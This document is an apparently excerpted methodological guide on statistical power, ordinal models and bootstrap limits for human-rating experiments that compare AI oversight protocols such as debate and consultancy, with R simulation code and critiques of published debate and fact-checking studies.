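Bootstrapping an average rating still assumes equal steps between grades. In the earlier false alarm, where debate lowered the average rating by 0.26 only because it widened the latent spread, 5,000 resamples would produce an interval around −0.26.

In the Netflix ratings, users gave films an average of 3.616 stars on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays. In ten two-way resamples, the average difference was about eight times its standard deviation, so it seems real. Owen found that generous users gave even higher ratings on Sundays, while users who were hard to please gave even lower ones. Because high ratings are more common, these more extreme ratings raised the Sunday average. A team worried that more extreme grading could shift its averages can bootstrap a statistic that uses only the order of the grades, and publish the distribution of grades alongside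 it.

A bootstrap can't make up for having too few overseers. Resampling five overseers with replacement can produce only 126 different samples, and none of them includes anyone new. If all five happen to trust critics, the interval will not reflect how sceptical people would respond.

Such intervals are also too narrow. McCullagh shows that resampling *b* blocks gives a variance that is only (*b* − 1)/*b* times what it should be. For five overseers, that makes the standard error 11 per cent too small. The percentiles also don't account for the uncertainty in a spread estimated from five people, which a t-test does by using 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. If overseers' gains are normally distributed, a nominal 95 per cent interval from resampling five overseers will contain the true average only about 85 per cent of the time.

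In the invented experiment, drawing within groups of 12 overseers and 15 outputs causes a similar but smaller shortfall. It lowers the two-way standard error from 0.23 to 0.22, still above the correct value.

### Simulations for small AI evaluations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested bootstraps and other methods on simulated AI evaluations. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data and sample size. In the paired simulations, each item received a score under two conditions, and the researcher checked how often a 95 per cent interval contained the true average difference:

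| Data and method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5, percentile bootstrap | 91.3% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Ratings from 1 to 5, t-interval | 94.2% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Right-or-wrong scores, percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Right-or-wrong scores, Bonett–Price interval | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The results support this advice for right-or-wrong scores, although the simulations deliberately included extreme cases. In samples from real benchmark results, intervals from the same bootstrap contained the true difference 83.0 per cent of the time with 15 items and 95.5 per cent with 100.

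The case is weaker for 1 to 5 ratings. The bootstrap's coverage fell short by about two percentage points at 30 items and less than half a point at 100. The two small-sample errors described above would produce similar shortfalls for normally distributed data, with coverage of about 92, 94 and 95 per cent at 15, 30 and 100 items.

The tests of paired 1 to 5 ratings also performed similarly. Across all sample sizes, the false-positive rate was 5.7 per cent for the bootstrap, 4.7 for the paired t-test, 4.1 for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and 2.7 for the permutation test. The package uses the signed-rank test by default for such ratings, although that test assumes equal steps between grades.

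None of these simulations had crossed overseers. They varied the items, so an interval that performs well in them would still miss differences between overseers in the invented experiment, just as resampling outputs alone does. They also compared conditions whose distributions had the same shape, so they did not test for false alarms when one protocol has a wider spread.

#### When a model replaces the human grader

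The paper's main concern is the use of language models to grade material in place of people. If the model consistently favours one condition, that bias will be present in every resample, so a bootstrap can't reveal it. In an oversight experiment, this could happen if a model rather than experts graded the overseers' written assessments. If the model is itself the overseer under study, its bias is part of what the experiment measures.

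Arawjo demonstrates the problem with 860 essays that students learning English wrote on four topics. Six language models graded the essays, and their average scores agreed fairly well with human grades on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted κ = 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). A Kruskal–Wallis test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

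The package corrects for this with prediction-powered inference. To compare averages, this method takes the model's average score for all the items and adds the average difference (human score minus model score) on a random subset. The resulting interval includes the uncertainty in that correction. With a version adapted to ranks, the p-value for the essays rose to 0.31. The corrected test was significant in 5 per cent of 300 repetitions with different random subsets.

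The correction is needed even when the model's grades agree closely with people's. In simulations of 1 to 5 ratings, uncorrected tests gave the most false positives when weighted κ was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because less noisy scores make a small, consistent bias easier to detect. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 randomly chosen human grades per condition and tuning the model on separate data. The paper leaves corrections for ordinal regression and linear mixed models to future work, so teams using either with model-graded assessments cannot yet rely on the package to correct their results.

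## Planning the sample and knowing what the model choice does to power

If debate widens the gap between better and worse outputs by 0.30 of a grade, the invented experiment, with a standard error of 0.19, had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The team could have calculated this chance, called the test's power, before recruiting anyone. More overseers or more outputs would have raised it. Some researchers argue that an ordinal model would have raised it too, perhaps by as much as doubling the number of outputs would.

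### The smallest gain the experiment can detect

Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the true effect must then be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that 80 per cent of estimates land beyond that point. The smallest gain a design can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 times the standard error from the variance formula. The table uses the same values as before (0.6 for the variation in overseers' gains, 0.4 for outputs and 0.9 for the residual), and every overseer rates every output.

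| Overseers | Outputs | Ratings | Standard error | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60 | 1,440 | 0.186 | 0.52 |
| 48 | 60 | 2,880 | 0.151 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 120 | 2,880 | 0.158 | 0.44 |
| 240 | 60 | 14,400 | 0.114 | 0.32 |
| unlimited | 60 | unlimited | 0.103 | 0.29 |
| 24 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.122 | 0.34 |

Ten times as many overseers reduce the detectable gain only from 0.52 to 0.32, and no number of them can bring it below 0.29, because the part of the variance that comes from outputs, 4σₜ²/*q*, depends only on the number of outputs. In any experiment that samples both people and materials, power levels off if one sample stays fixed, however large the other becomes. With 60 outputs and a true gain of 0.20, power cannot exceed 49 per cent.

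To detect a gain of 0.30 with 60 outputs, the team would need about 709 overseers and more than 42,000 ratings. It could instead collect 240 outputs, divide them into four sets of 60 and assign 16 overseers to each set. That design detects the same gain with 64 overseers and 3,840 ratings. Each overseer still does 60 sessions, but the ratings cover more people and outputs, so no single person or output affects the result much.

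Spreading the same 1,440 ratings across more overseers and outputs would make smaller gains detectable. If 60 overseers each rated 24 outputs from a pool of 120, the smallest detectable gain would fall from 0.52 to 0.40. This design would require recruiting and training more overseers, and experts would have to provide 120 reference grades instead of 60.

Giving each overseer only one protocol is far less efficient, because differences in overseers' ability to tell better outputs from worse ones no longer cancel out. Suppose overseers' gaps, averaged over the two protocols, have a standard deviation of 0.8. Their gaps under a single protocol then have a variance of 0.8² + (0.6/2)² = 0.73, because each overseer's gap is their average plus half their gain under debate, and minus half their gain under consultancy. With 12 overseers per protocol, the overseers' contribution to the variance is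 2 × 0.73/12 = 0.122, instead of 0.015. The smallest detectable gain rises to about 1.05, which is more than the whole gap under consultancy. The team would need about 130 overseers to bring the smallest detectable gain back to 0.52.

All these figures depend on guesses about how much overseers and outputs vary. If the standard deviation of overseers' gains were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the first row of the table would show 0.79. A small pilot study can't estimate that standard deviation precisely. With eight people, the 95 per cent interval runs from about two-thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate. The team should calculate the sample size for several plausible values and be wary of choosing the most convenient one. The multiplier of 2.8 is also slightly too low for 24 overseers, because it treats the standard error as known. A t-test would need about 2.9.

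Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the original design, an estimated gain has to be at least 0.36 to be significant. If the true gain is 0.30, every significant positive estimate will be too large, and their average will be 0.49. Readers who see only the significant results will think debate works much better than it does.

### Three raters and 100 items

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that experiments in which people rate the output of language systems were often too small. They extracted 117 comparisons between a new system and the best earlier one from 41 papers at the 2019 meeting of EMNLP, a conference on language technology. Of the experiments, 69 per cent used 100 items or fewer, and 57 per cent collected three ratings per item. Thirty-four per cent did not report how many ratings each item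 received, and 28 per cent did not report the total number of raters.

To estimate the power of such experiments, Card and colleagues fitted linear mixed models to several large sets of ratings, all converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and simulated new experiments from the results. With the higher of two levels of variation, which was typical of their datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of 0.2 or more, or 0.8 of a grade on a 1 to 5 scale. With the lower level, the same design still could not reliably detect a difference of 0.05, or 0.2 of a grade. Detecting that difference took ten or more ratings per item.

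These figures describe practice in 2019, and today's evaluations may differ in size and in the kind of text rated, but the power arithmetic is the same. With the values used for the invented experiment, three overseers who each rated 100 outputs under a counterbalanced design could detect a gain in discrimination only if it was at least 1.15 grades. Even with unlimited outputs, the minimum would be 0.97 grades, because three people are too few to show how overseers in general respond to debate. Card and colleagues likewise recommend larger samples, especially more raters per item.

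### Can an ordinal model replace half the outputs?

Card and colleagues treated ratings as numbers when simulating and analysing them. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argue that this further reduces the power of already underpowered experiments. They first fitted cumulative-link models with a probit link to existing ratings of computer-generated text, including summaries, chat replies and restaurant descriptions. The datasets contained about 3,000 to 41,000 ratings each, and most used a six-point scale.

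The fitted models supplied realistic thresholds and realistic amounts of variation between raters and between items. Howcroft and Rieser then simulated comparisons of two text-generating systems under every combination of these settings:

- **Variation:** the smallest, the average or the largest variances found in the six-point datasets.
- **Ratings per text:** 3 or 10.
- **Items per system:** 50, 100 or 500.
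- **True difference between systems:** 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the average distance between neighbouring thresholds.

Each simulated participant rated 25 items and never saw the same item from both systems. For each combination, Howcroft and Rieser generated 100 experiments, analysed each with both a linear and an ordinal mixed model, and counted how often each model gave a p-value below 0.05.

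They report that the ordinal model was always more likely than the linear model to detect the difference. Its advantage was largest when ratings varied a lot and when the true difference was small. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. The advantage almost disappeared in an additional simulation with extremely low variation.

Nine of the 12 differences that Howcroft and Rieser had estimated between real systems were smaller than 0.46 on the latent scale, or 0.75 of a threshold distance. According to their simulations, a study with 100 items and three ratings per text would need an ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80 per cent power, unless variation was low. They conclude that most human evaluations of generated text are too small to detect typical differences.

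#### How far to trust the result

The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, so the ordinal analysis had exactly the right assumptions and the linear analysis did not. Robitzsch's objection to earlier simulations applies here as well. The two systems also had equal latent spreads, so the results can't show what happens when one protocol makes judgements more erratic.

A hundred runs give only a rough estimate of power, with a standard error of 5 percentage points when power is 50 per cent and 4 points when it is 80 per cent. The size of the ordinal model's advantage in any single setting is therefore uncertain, and so is the comparison between 50 and 100 items. This error doesn't explain the overall advantage, because both models were fitted to the same simulated data and the ordinal model had higher power across dozens of settings.

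False positives are a more serious concern. All four simulated differences were larger than zero, so the published results do not show how often either model would report a difference between identical systems. A test that gives too many false positives will also detect more real effects, but power gained this way is worthless.

The ordinal model's advantage in the smallest experiments could come partly from how Howcroft and Rieser calculated p-values. For the linear model, they used a package that corrects p-values for small samples. For the ordinal model, they used the p-values from the *ordinal* package, which are based on z-values and have no such correction. An experiment with 50 items per system, three ratings per text and 25 texts per participant has only 12 participants. If differences between those 12 people dominate the standard error, an uncorrected test has a false-positive rate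 of nearly 8 per cent instead of 5, and up to 9 percentage points more power than a corrected test. The missing correction can't explain much of the advantage in experiments with 500 items, which have at least 120 participants.

A separate calculation also suggests that the benefit of an ordinal model is usually much smaller than that of doubling the sample. The calculation assumes independent ratings and a small shift on a logistic latent scale. With the grade probabilities for consultancy in the case worked by hand, comparing averages retains 98 per cent of the information, so switching to an ordinal model is equivalent to collecting about 2 per cent more ratings. If half the ratings are 5s, comparing averages retains 91 per cent, and the switch is equivalent to about 10 per cent more ratings. Large differences between raters and between texts could increase the benefit by pushing more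 ratings to the ends of the scale, which fits Howcroft and Rieser's finding that the benefit grew with variation.

Howcroft and Rieser tested a simple difference between two systems, but debate's gain in discrimination is an interaction, and an interaction can appear in a linear model but not in an ordinal one, or the reverse. In the invented experiment, debate also makes overseers more severe. With the thresholds used earlier, this would widen the gap in average ratings by about 0.07 even if the latent gap stayed the same. A linear model includes this 0.07 in its estimate of the gain, so it may appear more powerful than an ordinal model. If debate made overseers more lenient instead, the linear model would tend to miss a real gain on the latent scale.

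Using an ordinal model is therefore not a good reason to plan a smaller experiment. Howcroft and Rieser's other recommendations, to increase the number of items and participants and to reduce noise in the ratings, are safer. When researchers collected new ratings for one of the datasets, giving raters clearer definitions and training on the scale, the raters agreed more closely.

### Real ratings analysed both ways

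Simulations show how models perform when the true effect is known. Real datasets can show how often the choice of model changes a conclusion, but not which model is right.

In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) asked 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to watch clips of live television. The captions came either from the original broadcast or from speech-recognition software, and appeared either in time with the speech or after a delay. Participants rated the quality of the captions and their own understanding from 1 to 7, producing 4,832 ratings of each. The researchers analysed the ratings with linear mixed models, then refitted three of them as cumulative-link mixed models.

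The two methods agreed on statistical significance at the 5 per cent level for 12 of the 13 effects tested. They differed on whether a participant's hearing status changed how delay affected the two kinds of caption. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.056 with the linear model and 0.018 with the ordinal one.

Thompson and colleagues attribute the similarity to the shape of the ratings. In every condition, fewer than 21 per cent of the quality ratings were at the top of the scale and fewer than 21 per cent were at the bottom, and the ratings were not strongly skewed. This explanation is reasonable, but it fits the understanding ratings less well. Up to 37 per cent of those were 7s and they were more skewed, yet the two methods still agreed.

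Large effects are probably another reason. A broadcast delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds, lowered average quality ratings from 5.09 to 3.66, and almost any analysis of thousands of ratings would detect that. The only conclusion that changed was already close to the significance threshold, as Kaiser and Lepinteur's work on renumbered scales would suggest.

In the captioning study, the linear model gave the larger F-statistic for 12 of the 13 effects, so the study offers little support for the idea that ordinal models are always more powerful. F-statistics from different kinds of model are not perfectly comparable, but a large and general advantage for ordinal models should have produced the opposite pattern. Both analyses had random intercepts for participants and clips but no random slopes. If delay bothers some viewers much more than others, the standard errors are too small in both analyses,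 and comparing their results will not reveal the problem.

The second study found larger disagreements. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts and four AI systems rate 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. A language model played the counsellor under one of three conditions, and another model played the client. The scale ran from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The main question was whether the gap between the AI systems' ratings and the experts' varied across the three conditions, which is an interaction.

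| Study and effect | Linear model | Ordinal model |
|---|---|---|
| Captions: source × delay, quality | F = 199.5, p < 0.001 | F = 173.7, p < 0.001 |
| Captions: source × delay, understanding | F = 107.2, p < 0.001 | F = 87.7, p < 0.001 |
| Captions: source × delay × hearing status, quality | F = 4.8, p = 0.056 | F = 6.1, p = 0.018 |
| Counselling: evaluator × condition, overall quality | χ² = 83.3, p < 0.001 | χ² = 104.0, p < 0.001 |
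| Counselling: evaluator × condition, empathy | χ² = 12.9, p = 0.115 | χ² = 19.7, p = 0.012 |

For empathy, the interaction was significant only in the ordinal model. For the other four outcomes, it was significant in both models, but the ordinal model gave the larger test statistic. At first glance, this matches Howcroft and Rieser's simulations.

The evaluators differed greatly in how much their ratings varied. Experts' empathy ratings had standard deviations between 0.77 and 0.97 within each condition, while GPT-5.5 gave a 4 in every run under two of the three conditions. Unequal spreads can distort the results of both kinds of model, so neither p-value is reliable. Only the ordinal model found an interaction, which may be real or a false positive.

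The experts' ratings alone give a fairer comparison, because their spreads were more alike. Both methods showed an effect of counsellor condition on all five outcomes, with similar test statistics. For the weakest effect, χ² was 11.8 in a linear model with an extra random intercept for each batch of sessions, and 12.6 in the ordinal model.

That weakest effect concerned "softening sustain talk", which means responding well when a client argues against change. In the primary linear analysis, one set of instructions improved the counsellor's score by 0.33 (p = 0.051), and the ordinal analysis also favoured those instructions. But when Kiuchi and colleagues compared the sessions that each expert had rated together, the difference was 0.24, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.26 to 0.73. They describe the result as uncertain, which is sensible because it depended at least as much on how the analysis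 handled repeated ratings as on the choice between a linear and an ordinal model.

### Estimating power by simulation

The 2.8 rule is good enough for a first estimate, but it applies to average ratings. A team that plans to fit a cumulative-link model should simulate the whole experiment. Card and colleagues describe the general method, which is to generate a dataset with a known effect, run the planned test, repeat both steps many times, and count how often the result is significant and in the right direction.

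Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, did this for a cumulative-link mixed model. They studied the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements more when they have seen them before. Participants rated new and repeated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) immediately, a day, a week and a month after first seeing the repeated ones. The main question was whether the effect of repetition changed over time, which is an interaction, as debate's gain is.

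The researchers first chose the smallest effect worth detecting, a change of a tenth of a scale point in the repetition effect between any two delays. That was about 0.14 on the log-odds scale, and smaller than any repetition effect in the 17 comparable studies they reviewed. This is better than copying the estimate from an earlier study, which may be inflated if that study was small.

To get realistic variances, Henderson and colleagues refitted data from an earlier experiment with an ordinal model that had random intercepts and slopes for both participants and statements. In the original analysis, people rated true statements as truer than false ones, even though the researchers had chosen statements whose truth people would not know. That effect was no longer detectable in the new analysis. Henderson and colleagues suspect it appeared originally because the earlier analysis ignored differences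 between statements.

A model with every random slope would have taken too long to fit thousands of times, so they kept only the slopes for the effect under test. They also ran simulations with an effect of zero to check that leaving out the other slopes did not raise the false-positive rate. Each point on their power curve came from 100 simulations. They aimed for 95 per cent power with 440 participants at the end of the study, and recruited 608 to allow for dropouts.

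The same approach for the invented experiment would be:

1. Choose the smallest gain in discrimination that would affect a decision, in grades, and convert it to the logit scale.
2. Fit an ordinal mixed model to earlier ratings of similar outputs to estimate the thresholds and the variation between overseers and between outputs.
3. Generate new overseers, outputs and ratings with the planned counterbalancing, including likely dropouts.
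4. Fit the model from the analysis plan and record the estimate and p-value.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times with the chosen gain, and again with a gain of zero.
6. Change the numbers of overseers and outputs until power is high enough and the false-positive rate is close to 5 per cent.

In R, steps 3 to 5 could look like this:

```r
library(ordinal)

one_run <- function(p, q, gain) {
  d <- expand.grid(overseer = 1:p, output = 1:q)
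  d$G <- ifelse(d$output <= q/2, 0.5, -0.5)
  d$D <- ifelse((d$overseer <= p/2) == (d$output %% 2 == 1),
                0.5, -0.5)
  d$DG <- d$D * d$G
  quality <- 1 - 0.95*d$D + 1.6*d$G + gain*d$DG +
    rnorm(p, 0, 0.8)[d$overseer] +
    rnorm(p, 0, 1.0)[d$overseer] * d$DG +
    rnorm(q, 0, 0.8)[d$output] +
    rnorm(q, 0, 0.7)[d$output] * d$D +
    rlogis(p * q)
  d$rating <- cut(quality, c(-Inf, -2, -0.5, 1, 2.5, Inf),
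                  labels = 1:5, ordered_result = TRUE)
  d$overseer <- factor(d$overseer)
  d$output <- factor(d$output)
  m <- clmm(rating ~ D * G +
              (1 | overseer) + (0 + DG | overseer) +
              (1 | output) + (0 + D | output), data = d)
  coef(summary(m))["D:G", c("Estimate", "Pr(>|z|)")]
}

real <- replicate(1000, one_run(24, 60, gain = 0.5))
null <- replicate(1000, one_run(24, 60, gain = 0))
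mean(real[1, ] > 0 & real[2, ] < 0.05)   # power
mean(null[2, ] < 0.05)                   # false-positive rate
```

The four `rnorm` terms are, in order, the overseers' severity, the variation in their gains, how good each output looks and how much debate changes its ratings. `rlogis` adds the random variation in each judgement, and `cut` turns judged quality into a grade. The numbers are rough values for the invented experiment, and a real team should replace them with its own estimates. If any runs fail to converge, the team should count them and apply the fallback from its analysis plan, because dropping them could make power look better than it is.

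The number of runs matters most when estimating the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 5 per cent, 100 runs could easily give an estimate anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, while 1,000 runs will usually give one between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. If the uncorrected z-values from `clmm` give too many false positives, the team can use a stricter cutoff, such as the p-value that only 5 per cent of the zero-gain runs fall below.

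The same simulated datasets also allow a fair test of Howcroft and Rieser's claim for the team's own design. The team can fit a linear mixed model to them, set each model's cutoff to produce 5 per cent false positives, and compare the models' power. It should repeat the comparison with a wider latent spread under debate. If the false-positive rate rises, the planned analysis needs to let the spread differ between protocols, and a larger sample will not fix the problem.

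### When to stop collecting ratings

A sample-size calculation assumes that the team collects the planned number of ratings and tests the result once. If the team checks the p-value along the way and stops as soon as the result is significant, each check adds to the risk of a false positive. With two equally spaced looks at the data, each at the 5 per cent level, the false-positive rate is about 8 per cent, and with five it is about 14 per cent.

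The team can still test the data early if it plans to in advance. With two tests, using the 2.9 per cent level both times keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. A common alternative is to use about 0.5 per cent for the first test and 4.8 per cent for the final one. This makes early stopping rare, but the final test loses almost no power.

In the invented experiment, the team should look at the results only when the design is balanced, for example after six overseers from each half of the counterbalancing plan have rated all 60 outputs. The team then has half the ratings but 59 per cent of the information about debate's gain, because additional overseers don't reduce the variation between outputs. The limits above assume that half the ratings contain half the information, so they are slightly too strict here, which does no harm.

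Stopping early tends to exaggerate the effect even when the error rate is correct. With 12 overseers and the strict first limit, the team would stop only if the estimated gain were at least 0.68, more than twice the 0.30 assumed above. The report should say that the experiment stopped early and give the stopping rule.

Adding overseers until the result becomes significant is especially risky if the model has no random slope for outputs. A model with random slopes only for overseers had a false-positive rate of 10 per cent with 24 overseers. With 240 overseers and the same 60 outputs, the rate would be about 40 per cent. He and Lee found a similar rise when they added participants.

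The team could also keep recruiting overseers until the estimate is precise enough, for example until the 95 per cent interval for debate's gain extends no more than 0.3 of a grade either side of the estimate. That would take about 48 overseers. This rule has little effect on the false-positive rate, because the width of the interval gives almost no information about whether debate is better or worse. With 60 outputs, however, the interval always extends at least 0.20 of a grade either side, so a team that wants more precision has to collect more outputs.

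## Judging published oversight comparisons

Most published comparisons of oversight protocols record only whether the overseer was right, so researchers analyse them with logistic regression or simple tests on counts. Readers can still ask the same questions as they would about a graded experiment: what the overseers recorded, how many people and outputs the researchers sampled, whether the test accounts for variation between people, between outputs, or both, and whether a graded analysis would have been possible. The answers are often in a statistical appendix, so the researchers may have included random effects even if the main text doesn't mention them.

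The table covers four recent experiments with human overseers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. The other two are by Carro and colleagues, on scientific developments, and by Recchia and colleagues, on questions about law, medicine and an artificial language.

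| Study | Verdict | People and material | Variation in the main regression or test | Graded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | sentence accurate or inaccurate | ten groups of about 72 people, 280 sentences | participants | confidence, four points |
| Carro and colleagues | which of two statements is true | 92 people in one debate condition, 80 in consultancy, ten topics | participants, one session each | confidence, 0–100 |
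| Rahman and colleagues | claim true or false | 68 people, 121 claims, 896 sessions | participants | confidence, 0–100 |
| Recchia and colleagues | which of two answers is right | 192 people, four questions each | participants and questions, where the model could be fitted | probability of each answer |

### Help with checking facts

Jain and colleagues built a model that searches the web and rates a sentence as accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between valid runs as its confidence. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, the model was right 87.7 per cent of the time. The majority vote of people recruited online was right 80.6 per cent of the time. When people decided the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, combined accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent.

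In a mixed-effects logistic regression, the combination was significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012). The two methods give identical labels to 1,638 sentences, so the whole gain comes from about 31 extra correct labels among the other 280. The regression has random intercepts for the sentence and for the source of the label. The source intercept is an odd choice, because two sources (AI and human) are too few to estimate a variance from. But in a separate regression on the 280 sentences alone, people were also more accurate than the AI, by 71.3 to 60.5 per cent (p = 0.006). A bigger concern is that the researchers chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on the same sentences used to test it, which makes 89.3 per cent slightly optimistic, as they acknowledge.

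Next, nine groups of people each saw different parts of the model's output, and a tenth group worked without help. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted people were right 67.3 per cent of the time. People who saw the model's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 per cent of the time (β = 0.308, standard error 0.136, p = 0.023). A figure caption gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3 per cent, but the coefficient fits 67.3.

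This regression has a random intercept for each participant but no random effects for sentences. All ten groups judged the same sentences, so differences in difficulty largely cancel, but the evidence may help more with some sentences than with others. If its effect varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logit scale, the value used for outputs in the power simulation, the standard error would rise to 0.142 and the p-value to 0.03. The p-value would exceed 0.05 only if the standard deviation were above about 1.3. With 280 sentences, leaving out sentence effects probably matters little.

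The number of comparisons matters more, because Jain and colleagues compared nine versions with the baseline and mention no correction. Under the Holm method, the smallest of nine p-values has to be below 0.0056. Dunnett's test, which allows for the shared baseline, is a little less strict but still requires a z-value of about 2.7, and the z-value for this result is 2.3. The result could stand without correction if the researchers had singled out this version in advance, but they describe several possible outcomes without favouring one.

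Later rounds are inconclusive. In a follow-up, people with search results and quotations brought combined accuracy to 91.3 per cent, significantly above the earlier 89.3 (p = 0.001). But the 89.3 came from the first round, and the follow-up was open to people who had already practised in earlier rounds. By the final round, unassisted people were right on 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences, up 6.8 percentage points from the round that tested the nine versions, a larger gain than the 6 points the evidence had seemed to add. When Jain and colleagues compared people within the final round, they found no significant benefit from the evidence.

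The evidence of harm is stronger. People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did much worse on the sentences the model got wrong (β = −0.768, p < 0.001). Neither a correction for nine comparisons nor moderate variation between sentences would overturn this result. In the final round, showing people everything, including the model's confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004).

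### Improvement after debate and advantage over consultancy

Carro and colleagues report that debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028 after a Holm correction). The study had 507 participants and five conditions, but this result comes from the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading one debate. Nineteen of them changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The researchers compared these two counts with McNemar's test, which checks whether answers improved after the debate but does not compare debate with consultancy.

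Each person judged only one debate, but the debates covered ten topics, so many people shared a topic. In a similar condition, the researchers resampled whole topics to account for this. Their interval for final accuracy was 49 to 67 per cent, no wider than the interval of about 48 to 69 per cent that comes from treating people as independent. Resampling only ten topics makes an interval slightly too narrow, but shared topics don't seem to be a serious problem here.

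In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. People who read a debate finished 9 points above the consultancy group, but a simple test on the published figures gives a p-value of 0.24 for that difference. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives a difference of 19 points and a p-value of 0.03 before any correction, partly because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. With groups of 92 and 80 people, a test of final accuracy could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.

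In two other conditions, another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one condition and 4 in the other. Across all 324 people, the gain is 10 points, with 58 changes to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Chance would rarely produce such an imbalance (p < 0.001), so people probably correct themselves after reading a debate, though by less than the headline figure. Even in this larger sample, the evidence that the gain differs from the change under consultancy is weak (p of about 0.10).

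Carro and colleagues found their largest gain for human overseers, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when they weighted the votes of three people by each person's confidence. They formed the groups of three afterwards from people who had taken part in the debate conditions, so the result is not independent confirmation.

Rahman and colleagues compared debate and consultancy directly, with 448 sessions of each. Final answers were right 70.1 per cent of the time after debate and 60.0 per cent after consultancy (p < 0.01). A test that treats every session as independent gives a z-value of 3.2. Dependence between sessions would have to multiply the variance by about 2.6 to make the difference non-significant. If the dependence came only from people taking part in several sessions, the correlation between one person's sessions would have to be about 0.25, which seems high for right-or-wrong answers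 to different claims.

The order of the sessions is a more likely problem. All 68 participants did consultancy first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy before each session was only slightly higher in the debate phase (63.2 against 61.4 per cent), so the chosen participants probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at weighing arguments, and they had more practice. No random effect can correct for this, but counterbalancing the order of the protocols would have prevented much of it.

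Rahman and colleagues also conclude that debate helps most when people hold mainstream beliefs about COVID-19. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for that group (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). One significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two effects differ. The researchers tested the difference with a logistic regression, which gave an odds ratio of 1.55 (95 per cent interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). The model has a random intercept for each participant, but no random slope for protocol and no effect for claims. Adding those would probably widen the interval, so the conclusion would still lack support.

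### How often the consultant is right

Rahman and colleagues' consultants argued for the right answer in 218 of the 448 sessions. According to the published breakdown, people's final answers were right in 84 per cent of those sessions and 37 per cent of the others. If people always responded to consultants this way, they would be more accurate with a consultant that was right more than 70 per cent of the time than they were with debate. Debate's 10-point advantage is therefore over a consultant that is wrong about half the time.

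Recchia and colleagues used a tougher baseline. Each of their participants could question a language model, GPT-3.5, that answered exactly three of that person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They finished with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger (p = 0.43). Overall accuracy was 71 per cent, below the 75 per cent participants would have reached by accepting the model's answer every time (p = 0.007).

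This doesn't rule out a useful benefit from the arguments. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups would run from about −2 to 10 points.

In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001). They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, which could explain the result without any improvement in judgement. Anyone who trusts a model less will tend to do better when it is wrong and worse when it is right, just as a severe overseer does better on bad outputs and worse on good ones. A test of whether the arguments helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones found no significant effect (p = 0.48). People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, with a Brier score (the average squared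 error of a probability) of 0.376 compared with 0.329.

Recchia and colleagues planned to include random effects for participants and questions in all their main regressions. Some of these models did not converge, and others gave singular fits, which usually means the program estimated some of the random variation as zero. The researchers published these results alongside those from simpler models without random effects. In one case the estimate changed from 0.17 to −0.17, but it was not significant in either model. Wherever the full model converged, it led to the same conclusion as the simple one, so readers can see that the lack of an overall benefit doesn't depend on whether the model includes random effects.

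### What the debaters know

Results also vary with whether the debaters have information the overseer lacks. Carro and colleagues note that debate beat consultancy in the experiments by Michael and colleagues, where the debaters could read a text hidden from the overseer. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker models in this setting, and Rahman and colleagues cite accuracy of up to 88 per cent for the human overseers. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, when the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the overseer answer directly.

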